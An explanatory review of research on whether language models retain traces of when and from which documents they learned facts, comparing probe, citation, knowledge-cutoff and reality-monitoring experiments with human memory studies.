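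Models often have information they can use on one kind of test but not another. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the article's text up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the article. Two questions followed the article's order, such as where Oasis played their first gig. The other two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

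By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34% directly. When they could write out intermediate reasoning first, this share fell to 11 or 12%. Across the models designed for such reasoning, writing it out recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. It recovered far fewer of the facts that they had not encoded, which suggests that reasoning mainly helped with retrieval.

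The definitions exaggerate the gap between encoding and recall. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it succeeds on at least one of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it succeeds on all four questions. If it had a 0.9 probability of success on each task and question, independently, it would encode 1 − 0.1², or 99%, of the facts and know only 0.9⁴, or 66%. Success on one surely makes success on another more likely, so the true effect is smaller than in this example.

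Comparing question formats avoids this problem, and it showed that the models could recognise answers they had trouble producing. When GPT-5 had to produce the answers, it recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when questions followed the article's order and 74% when they reversed it. When Calderon and colleagues offered multiple-choice answers, reversed questions were easier than those in the article's order for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four.

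In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to judge whether a proposed cure was correct before they could name it. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to name the cure collapsed, while their judgements worsened more slowly and levelled off. Orhan similarly found that loss still differed between old and new sentences after the ability to complete the old ones was gone.

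Davidson and colleagues also replaced the answers in the training sentences and continued training. The models then produced the new answers but accepted both the new and the old ones as correct. The training sentences had never included a statement that the old answers were wrong.

None of this requires two processes, because a single graded strength can support recognition long before it supports recall. Suppose training raises the probability of "Hoibalbali" from one in a million to one in a thousand. The model will almost never produce the name, because other answers are still more likely. But the name is now a thousand times more probable than an alternative that was equally unlikely before training, which may be enough for the model to choose correctly between the two.

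Davidson and colleagues connect the gap to dual-process theories of human memory, which can lead readers to equate recognition with familiarity and recall with recollection. The vocabulary of psychology can have the same effect. For example, *Familiarity Breeds Attempts* groups research on recall and recollection together and separates it from research on recognition.

Recall and recognition are kinds of test, whereas recollection and familiarity are kinds of evidence that people may use in a test. A recall test asks people to produce an item, while a recognition test shows them one and asks for a judgement. According to Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell (2022), in *Recognition Memory*, free recall depends more on how well people can organise and search their memories, because the test gives them no cues. A reader can recognise our paragraph because she recollects the train, and she can recall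 a nursery rhyme perfectly without recollecting any occasion when she heard it.

The models were also asked about facts in the world, whereas people in a psychologist's recognition test judge whether an item was on a list they studied. Whether Hoibalbali cures the disease doesn't depend on whether the model trained on that sentence. A model could therefore answer every factual question correctly without being able to tell which sentences it had trained on.

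### Counting documents

Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, came closer to asking about the training documents themselves. They invented between 1,000 and 64,000 diarists, each with one to eight short diary entries, and trained models on every entry as a separate document. They also trained the models on examples of the task, recalling all of a given diarist's entries in order. They then tested the models on diarists whose entries were in the training data but who did not appear in the task examples. An answer was correct only if it reproduced every entry without error and included no extra entries.

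Small models produced an apparently random number of entries, while larger ones, given enough training data, increasingly produced the right number. Prato and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently large model has some understanding of how much it knows about a topic. A model that stops after Tom's third entry must have some information that there is no fourth.

The model doesn't need to remember training on the diary entries to say how many Tom has. Each entry had a heading such as "Tom's Diary Entry 3", so the model could learn which numbers go with Tom, just as it might learn that a king had three sons. The correct answer would also still have been three if the training program had used each entry twice as often, because the question is about the number of entries rather than the number of exposures. To test memory of the training occasions, one would have to vary how often the model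 trained on each entry and ask it for that number.

How the text was divided into documents did affect what the models could later retrieve together. In a simpler version of the experiment, Prato and colleagues put all of a diarist's entries into one document, and the models did much better. The Flan-T5 models, one of the three families, were almost perfect in this version, although most of them did badly when the entries were separate. These results don't show that a model could tell a user how the text had been divided.

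### Ideas that return without their origin

People can also recall content without recalling where they met it. In cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism, a person presents someone else's idea as her own and believes that it is. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* describes experiments by Stark and colleagues in which people who had worked on improving other people's ideas later claimed many more of them as their own. Imagining the ideas had no such effect. The people who had worked on improving ideas still made these errors when the test explicitly asked them to consider where each idea had come from.

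Something similar happens with actions. *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* reports experiments in which people consistently claimed to have performed actions they had only watched someone else perform.

A songwriter who unknowingly reuses a melody she heard on the radio has retained the melody but does not recollect hearing it. If she did, she would know it was not hers. So even in people, reproducing content does not prove that they recollect encountering it. A model that reproduces a passage from its training data without marking it as a quotation is in a similar position, though it may have no belief about where the passage came from.

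Low loss would not necessarily indicate that a model was quoting, because models generally choose high-probability words, so their own new sentences have low loss too. A recited passage might stand out because the model assigns high probability even to its surprising words, but that would at most show that the wording was in the weights. The name of the radio station may remind the songwriter of the occasion, but a reminder can do the same for a model only if training left some information about the occasion in its weights.

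## Time: whether a model can tell when it learned something

Recollection can include the time of an encounter. A reader who remembers reading something on a train may also remember that it was last winter. If training left a similar detail in a model's weights, the assistant could say whether it learned something early or late in training, or which of two things it learned first.

### How people date a memory

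People do not usually retrieve a date along with a memory. Friedman (1993) reviewed the research in *Memory for the time of past events* and concluded that human memory has no single, natural code for time. Instead, people repeatedly work out when things happened, and he distinguished three kinds of information they could use.

The first is distance, or how long ago the event seems. Memories change as they age, perhaps becoming weaker or less vivid, which gives a rough impression of their age. The second is location, or where an event falls in a familiar pattern, such as the time of day, the seasons or the years someone spent at college. The third is order. According to one theory, people store the order of two events if the later one reminds them of the earlier one.

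Adults mostly rely on location, which means working out when an event happened from the details they remember. Friedman and Lyon (2005), in *Development of Temporal-Reconstructive Abilities*, describe a study in which people tried to date an earthquake nine months after it happened. Many worked out the time of day by recalling how close it had been to a routine event, such as lunch. Adults use distance, their impression of how long ago the event was, when they have no such details or have to answer very quickly.

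In Friedman and Lyon's experiment, an assistant gave two classroom demonstrations to 86 children aged about 4 to 13, either just before or just after Halloween. One demonstration included clues to the time, such as autumn leaves, a Halloween mask and straws for lunch. Three months later, the leaves were the only clue that more than a third of the children recalled. Eleven children, all in third grade or above, mentioned the leaves when explaining how they knew the month or season. To use the leaves for dating by location, a child has to remember them, know when leaves fall and think of connecting the two.

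Dating by distance requires no personal history, only a trace that changes with age and some idea of how it changes, so a network might be capable of it. But it tells people little about when older events happened. Friedman and Huttenlocher (1997), in *Memory for the Time of "60 Minutes" Stories and News Events*, asked people when an American television programme had broadcast particular stories, which were hard to link to other events of the time. People could tell the broadcast times apart for stories from the last month or two, but hardly at all for older ones. They dated news events accurately over the whole period.

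### Six stages of training

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, looked for a signal of training time in Llama-3.2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. They fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on a smaller dataset of short questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, such as when they were born and what they did. They replaced each name with a random alias such as "sjdhf", so the model could not use what it already knew about the person. They then divided the aliases into six groups and trained the model on one group at a time, going through each group five times. Each alias had four questions, so it appeared 20 times, all in the same stage of training.

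They then asked the model a question of a type that the training had not included, such as what "sjdhf" means, and recorded its activations. Averaging the activations over all the aliases from one stage gives a point, so the six stages give six points, c₁ to c₆. To put these points on a scale, Krasheninnikov and colleagues took the direction from the first stage to the last, averaged over several runs and questions:

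d = average of (c₆ − c₁), and position of stage k = d · cₖ.

In all four plotted runs, the positions followed the order of training. The definition of d favours a large gap between the first and last stages, so the evidence is the order of the middle four, which had 24 possible orders. Directions calculated from most other pairs of stages, including the last two, also put all six in training order.

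The averages can be in order even if individual aliases from different stages overlap. To classify individual aliases, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. To distinguish two stages, a probe calculates w · x + b from the activations x and picks one stage if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. The researchers fitted w and b on 80% of the aliases and tested the probe on the rest, so it could not succeed by memorising which alias belonged to which stage.

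The probes distinguished first-stage from last-stage aliases with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With more natural aliases, such as "prickly cyan mouse", and more varied sentences, accuracy was about 80%. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart, especially the early ones. When the researchers trained a model on all the groups mixed together, the probes did no better than chance. They found a similar signal in several Qwen2.5 models and in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. It also appeared when each stage was a single pass through text without repeats.

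One possible explanation is that the model is more confident about names it learned recently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by matching the probe's training examples from two stages on seven measures of the model's output, including its confidence, and separately on six measures of the size and spread of its activations. At most positions in the question, matching lowered the probe's accuracy no more than training it on a random sample of the same size. They conclude that such simple measures do not fully explain the signal, but they could not identify what does.

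They also tested whether a model could report the stage itself. They took a model that had gone through only two stages and trained it further to answer "A" or "B" when asked which stage an alias came from. It answered correctly 79.8% of the time for aliases they had left out of this extra training.

This is good evidence for the causal claim that a model's report depends on the trace of its training. The aliases were random strings, so nothing in the question could reveal the training stage, and the model could do better than 50% only by using what the two stages had left in its weights. However, it had first trained on thousands of aliases labelled with the right stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open whether a model can use these traces without such training.

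### Early subjects and early texts

All the questions about an alias came in the same stage, so the probes may have detected when the model learned about the alias rather than when it trained on a particular question. To separate the two, Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran another two-stage experiment in which every alias appeared in both stages, but with different questions. For example, the question about an alias's birth might come in the first stage and the one about its occupation in the second. The probes correctly identified the stage in which the model had trained on a given question only about 60% of the time.

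The difference grew with further training. The researchers continued training the six-stage model for 30 passes through all six groups shuffled together, which did not require it to keep the stages distinct. Probes still distinguished first-stage from last-stage aliases with about 63% accuracy, or about 60% for the more natural ones. In the experiment with individual questions, the signal disappeared after mixed training.

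The table gives these results as the sensitivity d′, calculated from accuracy = Φ(d′/2) on the assumption that the two distributions are normal with equal spread and the criterion is halfway between them.

| What the test asks | Who answers | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this alias in the first or the last of six stages? | Probe | over 90% | over 2.5 |
| The same, after 30 mixed passes | Probe | 63% | 0.7 |
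| Was this alias in the first or the second of two stages? | Trained model | 80% | 1.7 |
| Was this question in the first or the second of two stages? | Probe | 60% | 0.5 |
| The same, after mixed training | Probe | 50% | 0 |

The strong signal is therefore about subjects, as are the known-name directions that Ferrando and colleagues found. Krasheninnikov and colleagues connect the two findings, because the direction that separates trained aliases from untrained ones also puts the training stages in order.

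This signal is the less useful one for ordinary pretraining, because developers generally shuffle the data, which spreads the pages about a well-known subject over the whole run. If 10,000 pages mention Chopin, their average position will almost certainly be within 1% of the middle of the run, so the model did not learn about Chopin early or late. The same is true of any other subject with as many pages. Each page does have its own position in the run, but the probes could barely detect that kind of information even in a small, orderly experiment.

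### Whether this is a sense of distance

The signal resembles human dating by distance in some ways. It is graded, and it separates recent stages more clearly than old ones, much as people could tell apart only the more recent "60 Minutes" stories. It also responds to new exposures. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated one of the six stages at the end, that stage's point moved to the most recent position, so the signal does not record when the model first learned about an alias.

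The position of a stage's point also depends on the amount of training. Fifteen passes through a stage instead of five moved its point further towards the recent end. The stages stayed in order, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that a long stage could land closer to the recent end than a short one that came after it. Something learned thoroughly would then seem more recent than it was. One theory, that people judge how long ago something happened by the strength of the memory, predicts the same mistake.

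But people's impressions of how long ago something happened do not simply follow the strength of the memory. In *The effects of elapsed time and retrieval on young children's judgments*, 825 children compared how recent two school events were, shortly after recalling one of them. Recalling an event did not make it seem more recent, which counts against simple strength theories. The comparison with the network is imperfect, because repeating a training stage presents the material again, whereas recalling an event does not.

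The network's signal is not purely recency either, because the order of the six groups was still detectable after the mixed training, when the model had been exposed to all of them equally recently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the signal might reflect the average time of all exposures, but they doubt this too. After five passes through a stage and m mixed passes, the gap between two stages' average times is 5/(5 + m) of its original size, so it halves after five mixed passes and falls to a seventh after 30. If the signal reflected average time, accuracy should have kept falling, but it stayed mostly flat after the first few passes.

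The signal could also reflect the model's state when it learned each alias. During the first stage, the model was still adapting to this kind of question, so it may have stored those aliases somewhat differently. The signal would then be a lasting difference between stages rather than a measure of elapsed time.

Even if a model could reliably sense how long ago it learned something, it would not have an autobiographical timeline. A person can date her reading of a page to last winter because she remembers the train and her heavy coat. The texts processed alongside a given paragraph during pretraining are a random selection from the collection, so they do not identify a period, and the training procedure does not link them to the paragraph. It also does not record which of two documents came first, although the later update starts from weights that the earlier one changed.

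A model could still make an educated guess about a text's location in training. Developers typically use example conversations in post-training, so a text that looks like one probably came late. A person reasons similarly when she decides she must have read a textbook at university. But the model would give the same answer for an example conversation that was never in its training data.

People are also bad at dating events, as Friedman's review and the experiment with "60 Minutes" stories indicate. If people have no timestamps and have to construct their own chronology, it seems unfair to fault a model for lacking timestamps. This objection is right about accuracy, since a model that identifies the correct stage 80% of the time may well do better than a person trying to date an old television story.

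People usually date an event by recalling more about it and connecting it to something they can date, which can often improve on a vague impression. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a signal that separates aliases learned earlier from those learned later, but they found no details of a training stage that the model could use to check its answer.

### Traces of order in real pretraining

The order of training leaves traces in ordinary pretraining as well. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used these traces to show that one model derives from another. A palimpsest is a reused parchment on which the erased writing may still show. Similarly, later training examples weaken the effects of earlier ones without removing them entirely.

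Suppose a developer has published a model and suspects that a competitor is offering a modified version of it. She takes many texts from her training data and measures the probability that the competitor's model assigns to each one. She then calculates the rank correlation between these probabilities and the order in which she trained on the texts. Because she shuffled the data, an unrelated model should show no correlation. If the competitor's model derives from hers, it should tend to assign higher probabilities to the texts she used later.

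Kuditipudi and colleagues typically found correlations between 0.001 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, the later of two randomly chosen texts would have the higher probability only about 53% of the time, so the method is almost useless for dating one text. With n texts, however, a correlation of ρ is about ρ√n standard errors from zero. A correlation of 0.01 is therefore 0.1 standard errors from zero with 100 texts, but 10 with a million, which is overwhelming evidence that it isn't zero.

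The researchers tested more than 40 models derived from Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the chance of getting such a strong correlation from an unrelated model was at most one in 100 million. They also found strong evidence that the documentation of one widely used Pythia model names the wrong version of its training data. An OLMo model still showed the order of its first pass through the data after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens.

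This test works because the developer has a list of which text came when. A model answering a user has no such list, and it would have to judge from the strength of a single trace, which depends on several things:

strength ≈ number of exposures × initial effect of one exposure × share that survives.

In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, early and late documents ended up about equally detectable because early documents had a larger initial effect on the loss, but less of that effect survived. The initial effect was 0.084 for early documents, and 21% of it survived. For late documents it was 0.022, and 82% survived. This left an effect of about 0.018 in both cases, so even a perfect measurement of trace strength could not distinguish the early documents from the late ones. Banaei and colleagues point out that this result depends on how the learning rate changes during training, so later documents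 may leave stronger final traces in other runs.

Recency can also influence a model's answers without indicating when it learned anything. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training a model on one fact after another. After repeated training on the same statements, facts that the model could no longer give in answer to questions kept about 69% of their original gain in log-probability. When asked about these facts, the model often gave the most recently learned one instead, much as a person searching for a name may say the last one she heard.

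### Writing a date into the weights

If ordinary training does not leave a usable date, perhaps a developer could add one. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Engram Injection* for facts that change. For example, if a user says she prefers Boston and later changes her mind to Seattle, the model should answer "Boston" when asked about a time before the change and "Seattle" when asked about a time after it.

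Siavoshian and colleagues kept the weights of a small Qwen model fixed and trained a small set of additional weights on such facts. When they asked a question, they supplied the current time as a set of numbers, but not the facts or the dates on which the model had learned them. To choose the right answer, the model needed to know each fact's age, which is the current time minus the time of learning, and it could get the time of learning only from the weights.

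The clock represented time by sines and cosines at several scales. If a is the current time and b the time of learning, both at one of these scales, then

sin(a − b) = sin a · cos b − cos a · sin b.

A network that had stored sin b and cos b could therefore calculate the age by multiplying them by the clock's values. One of the two designs they compared included this multiplication, while the other only added the clock's values to the activations.

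The model learned the facts themselves well, recalling 92 of 100 in an early test without having them in its prompt. The main test used 62 pairs of questions, one about a time before a change and one about a time after it, and a pair counted only if both answers were right. In each question, the relevant fact was seven days old, an age the researchers had kept out of training. In the main setting, neither design got any pairs right. The same model got 59 right when it had the full dated history in its prompt, and all 62 when a search tool supplied four dated records.

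In earlier tests, the model had usually given the right version a higher probability than the wrong one for times included in its training. It seems to have learned which answer to prefer at those times, but not a date that it could use at other times. The evidence is limited to one small model and invented facts, and no independent human reviewer checked the scoring. The failure suggests that learning a fact is separate from learning when it applies, and that models can use dates far more easily when they are written in the context window. It doesn't show that weights cannot store dates.

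### When a text was written, when the model learned it, and the knowledge cutoff

People can easily confuse when a model learned something with when the text was written, or with the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data should contain little or nothing. For example, a clerk wrote the parish minutes in 1911. A model might have trained on them one afternoon in March 2025, and its developer might have taught it to say that its knowledge ends in January 2025.

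When training data is shuffled, the date a text was written is almost unrelated to when the model trained on it. The model may well have trained on a news report from December 2024 before it trained on the older minutes, so even a perfect memory for training order would not reveal which text was written first. A model can usually infer from a text's content when it was written, but this shows only that any training on the text happened after that date.

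The stated cutoff is different again, because a model can learn it like any other fact. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) compared the cutoff dates that models stated with the dates their developers gave. They also tested the models on 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, and looked for dates after which the quality of the answers suddenly dropped. The table shows some of the results.

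| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff stated by the model | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

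Llama 3.3 gave the same cutoff date as its developer, even though its answers got worse for events before that date. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, two years before its knowledge appeared to run out. OpenAI gave the same cutoff for GPT-3.5, so gpt-oss-120b may have repeated a date from text about GPT-3.5, or text generated by it, rather than reported when its own training data ended.

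The measured dates also may not show when a model's training data changed. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the two drops for Claude Sonnet 4 may correspond to different phases of training, but in their results, eleven models from nine developers have a first drop in the second half of February 2023. Nine developers are unlikely to have changed their training data at the same point, so the cause may be the questions or the text available on the web. Some of the later drops also reflect refusals to answer rather than a lack of knowledge.

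Even developers do not always mean the same thing by a cutoff. According to *FinCutBench* (2026), Anthropic says Claude Haiku 4.5 has reliable knowledge up to February 2025 and training data up to July 2025. The benchmark's own test of financial knowledge also put the cutoff at February 2025. Such a gap is expected because people keep writing about an event for months or years, so a collection that ends in July contains only the first few reports about June.

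A model could estimate its own cutoff as these testers did, by trying to recall events month by month and finding where its knowledge thins out. This would work only if the model could judge what it knows. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tests this by comparing accuracy on 2,226 dated facts with claims to know them. Even a good estimate would concern the dates of events in the texts, so it would not show whether the model trained on a particular text early or late in the run.

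## Source: whether a model can tell where it learned something

A person who has forgotten when she learned something may still know that it came from a newspaper and not from a friend. If an assistant could likewise tell where in its training data it learned something, it could name the document behind an answer and say that the document had been in the data.

### How people work out a source

In *Source Monitoring*, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out a framework to explain how people judge where a memory came from. In this framework, memories carry no source labels. According to *Monitoring what is real*, people may use several kinds of features to judge the source: the place and time, what the event looked or sounded like, its meaning and emotional quality, and traces of their own thinking. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that she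 heard it on the radio.

Reality monitoring is a special case of source monitoring in which a person judges whether a memory came from the outside world or from their own mind. Memories of perceived events tend to contain more sensory detail and context, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of mental work. A poet who remembers struggling to find a word therefore has some reason to think she came up with it herself.

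Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024) explain in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring* that naming a source takes more complete information than recognising an item as old. But full recollection is not always necessary. Hicks, Marsh and Ritschel found in *The role of recollection and partial information in source monitoring* that people often named the right source for items they said they merely knew rather than remembered. A vague impression can be enough if it fits only one of the possible sources.

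People also guess. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides that she must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. She can do this without remembering the occasion at all. Formal models separate such guesses from source memory. In a simple version, a reader remembers the source of a left-leaning statement with probability S, and otherwise guesses "left-wing paper" with probability g:

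P("left" | left-wing paper) = S + (1 − S) · g

P("left" | right-wing paper) = (1 − S) · g

If S is 0.2 and g is 0.8, she answers "left" for 84% of the statements that came from the left-wing paper and 64% of those that came from the right-wing one. The difference of 20 percentage points equals S. If nearly all the left-leaning statements she reads come from left-wing papers, she will usually be right, even though she remembers the source of only one in five.

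### Which cues pretraining could supply

Most of the features that people use to identify the source of a memory have no counterpart in pretraining. A letter, a radio transcript and a web page all reach a language model as tokens, without handwriting, a voice or a page layout. The texts processed alongside a document don't help identify its source, just as they don't help date it. Pretraining text also has no traces of mental work that could mark it as the model's own, because it comes from outside the model. Some of it may be the output of earlier models, but the training program treats that like any other text.

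The remaining clues to a text's source are its content and style. A document may state its origin in a byline, a web address or a copyright notice, and a model can learn this as it learns any other statement. If the developer removes these lines before training, the model can learn the origin only if another text mentions it. A model can also guess from style, for example that the parish minutes of 1911 came from a parish council, but it could make the same guess without having trained on the text.

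Models that answer without a search tool have a poor record of naming their sources. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises studies from 2023 and 2024 in which chat models invented 86% of their references in one case and up to 91% in another. Between 24% and 46% of the real references contained wrong attributions. Those models are now old, but their training also did not require them to connect a fact with the document that stated it.

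### Teaching a model to cite

Developers can try to fill this gap by adding source labels to the training data. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that insert markers beforehand from methods that trace an output to its origins afterwards, for instance by estimating how much each training example influenced it. Tracing is done by an investigator, but a model trained with inserted labels might itself learn to produce the label along with the fact.

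Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried this with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. They generated 100,000 documents, each containing facts about two to four invented people, and gave each document an identifier made from the first letters of those people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". Every fact appeared in only one document. They continued the model's pretraining on all the documents, then post-trained it on questions about half of them, with answers that ended in the right identifier. They then tested it on the other half, whose identifiers it had seen only in pretraining.

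How well the model cited its sources depended heavily on where the identifier appeared. When it appeared once, at the beginning or end of the document, the model cited poorly. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the model had linked the identifier to the document as a whole, while a question contains only one fact from it. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice was the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. A single identifier at the end also worked reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document before citing it.

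In early trials, the model showed a kind of source confusion, linking identifiers to facts from neighbouring documents in the same training sequence. Blocking the model from using those neighbours while it predicted an identifier solved the problem.

Surnames in the identifiers might have helped the model guess the answers. To check, the researchers compared questions about different people with the same surname, and found that the model's ten most likely identifiers hardly overlapped. The model was therefore not relying on the surname alone, but the surname may still have helped. In the two examples printed, both about people called West, five of the six top identifiers contain "wes". In a better test, the researchers replaced the identifiers with random eight-digit numbers, which contain no hints. The model still chose the right number 39.8% of the time, from about 100,000 options.

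Huang and colleagues then moved from invented biographies to Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, along with invented documents that were new to the models, using titles as identifiers. Adding the title after each passage, which they call passive indexing, achieved little. Active indexing, in which other language models generated many questions and answers about the documents, worked better. Some of these named a title and asked what the document said, while others gave an answer and cited the titles that supported it. The generated text was about seven times as long as the documents.

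The table shows the percentage of correct citations for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For questions about Wikipedia and web pages, a citation counted as correct if the document supported the claim. For the other two, it had to match the document the question came from.

| Documents | Qwen, post-training only | Qwen, passive indexing | Qwen, active indexing | GPT-4.1 |
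|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| Web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| Invented documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 | not tested |

GPT-4.1's scores of zero are weak evidence about its memory. The researchers restricted Qwen to titles that existed in the collection, but could not restrict GPT-4.1 this way. A language model had also made up titles for web pages that lacked a good one, and GPT-4.1 had no way of knowing those titles.

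A model can give a correct citation without remembering the source. In the Wikipedia row, Qwen reached 20% with no training on the labelled articles. It probably remembered some titles from its original pretraining, but a Wikipedia title is usually the name of the subject, so a model that knows what a question is about can often guess the title.

To test whether active indexing only improved the model's guessing, Huang and colleagues trained a model on the invented documents alone and ranked all 6,822 titles by how closely their meaning matched each question and answer. The right title ranked 208th on average. The model's citations were correct 55.9% of the time when the title was easy to guess and 40.0% of the time in the hardest group, where the right title ranked 761st on average. This is good evidence that the model learned to link facts to their source documents, though the ranking may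 miss some hints. For example, a model might recall other facts from the same document and guess the title from those.

A model can also learn to name a document's title from the full text, yet rarely be able to name it from a question and its own answer. After extra passes through the passively indexed documents, a model produced the right title for 74.6% of full documents, up from 27.0%. When it had only the question and its own answer, its accuracy was 6.0%, slightly worse than before the extra passes. With active indexing, accuracy was 95.2% from full documents and 54.2% from the question and answer.

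### Whether a correct citation is source memory

Suppose a newspaper report and a page on the town's website, both in the training data, state that the river rose 4.2 metres. An assistant gives this figure and cites the newspaper. The citation is a correct reference because the newspaper does state the figure, but it may be wrong if read as a claim about where the model learned it. The model may have learned the figure mainly from the website, or from both documents.

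The experiments could not detect this difference. Khalifa and colleagues placed each fact in only one document, and Huang and colleagues merged near-duplicates and scored citations by whether the document was the right one or supported the claim. Qwen had very probably trained on much of Wikipedia before the researchers added labels. When the model answers a question about a well-known subject and cites the article, it may have learned the fact earlier from unlabelled pages, and only the title from the labelled copy. To test this, researchers could train one model with the river's level in both documents and another with the figure deleted from the newspaper report, keeping everything else the same. If the second model still cited the newspaper as often, its citations would not depend on having read the figure there.

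Swapping labels tests whether citations follow the training data or what is plausible. Before training, a researcher could swap the identifiers of the newspaper report and the website. A model that had learned the labels would then cite the website for the newspaper's text, while a model that infers the source from content would still cite the newspaper. The subtraction from the formal model of source memory also applies here. S is the share of answers that name the newspaper when its label was attached to the text, minus the share that name it when the label was attached elsewhere.

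Neither team reports such a swap, but the random numbers provide similar evidence. No eight-digit number suits a document better than any other, so swapping two of them before training would only produce another random assignment. Guessing would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts, so nearly all of the 39.8% must come from learned links. This supports the causal claim that the model's answer depends on the trace of its training. For a labelled document, a correct random number is also strong evidence that the model trained on text carrying that label.

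This counts as source memory under the formal model, but it differs from what people usually mean by the term because the label was part of the text. The language model learned that the number goes with the fact the same way it learned that the person goes with her employer. Similarly, many people know that "To be, or not to be" comes from *Hamlet* without remembering where they first met the line. They learned the source as another fact, and would have it wrong if their teacher had named the wrong play. A reader who remembers the newspaper on the kitchen table has a memory besides the label, which could help her notice that the label was wrong. As far as anyone has tested, the language model in these experiments has no such check.

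### Labels that affect learning but cannot be read back

A source label can influence what a model learns even if the model can't reproduce the label later. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, which predates the experiment on training stages, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights on definitions of random aliases, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where the first string was a tag that stood for the source. Definitions with one tag always agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the data, while those with another tag never did.

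The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, each with one of the two tags, but with no questions and answers to confirm them. The model answered questions about the new aliases slightly but consistently better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. In one test, definitions with a tag that was new to the model did even better than those with the reliable tag, which the researchers could not explain. The model may therefore have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one.

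They also trained probes to predict which tag an alias's definition had carried, using the model's activations while it answered a question about that alias. The probes did no better than guessing, and they could not detect whether the alias had been given a definition. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so this does not prove that the tag was lost, but it suggests that the model did not look up the source to determine whether to rely on the definition.

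The probes succeeded when the definitions put the alias before the tag, probably because a language model learns to predict later text from earlier text. The model has to predict the tag from the alias in "xyz qwerty Cleopatra" but not in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". This also fits the poor results Khalifa and colleagues got with identifiers at the beginning of a document. On many ordinary pages, the headline, byline and name of the publication come first. They can help a model predict the article, but training on such a page gives it little practice in predicting the source from the article.

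People show a similar pattern to networks. According to *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance*, they consider a source's reliability when forming a belief, but seem to leave most of their beliefs without source tags.

### Words from the user and words from the model

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six models from the Gemma and Llama families on a task from research on people. In half the trials, the model was given a pair of related words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it was given only the first word and had to supply the second. It then had to say whether it had been given the second word or had come up with it itself.

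When asked within the same trial, all six models correctly identified all of their own words, but a model that always answered "my own" would also do so. Accuracy on supplied words ranged from 47.9% for the smallest Gemma model in one condition to 100% for Llama 3.3. In that condition, the Gemma model labeled about half of the supplied words as its own. Failure to copy the supplied word correctly was the best predictor of such errors.

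In a second experiment, the models completed 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about where the words came from. Mean accuracy was then 66.4% for words they were given and 47.6% for words they generated. Ranjan and colleagues relate this reversal to the source-monitoring framework, in which memories of perceived items contain more sensory and contextual detail. In this kind of task, people also tend to mistake words they imagined for words they saw.

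A preference for answering "from outside" could explain much of the reversal. Without feedback, the models gave that answer for 76.3% of the supplied words and 61.5% of the words they had written themselves. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.42. d′ was close to zero for most of the models, but for Llama 3.3 it was about 2.0 with the shorter list and 1.6 with the longer one. One Gemma model got every one of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs without feedback, which looks like a fixed answer rather than a faint memory.

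When the experimenters told the models after each answer whether it was right, the average gap disappeared, but the smallest Gemma model began to give reversed answers, with a d′ of about −0.95 on the shorter list. A model that is wrong this reliably must have some information that separates the two kinds of words. It fails to turn that information into the right answer, and a test that counted only correct answers would not have shown this.

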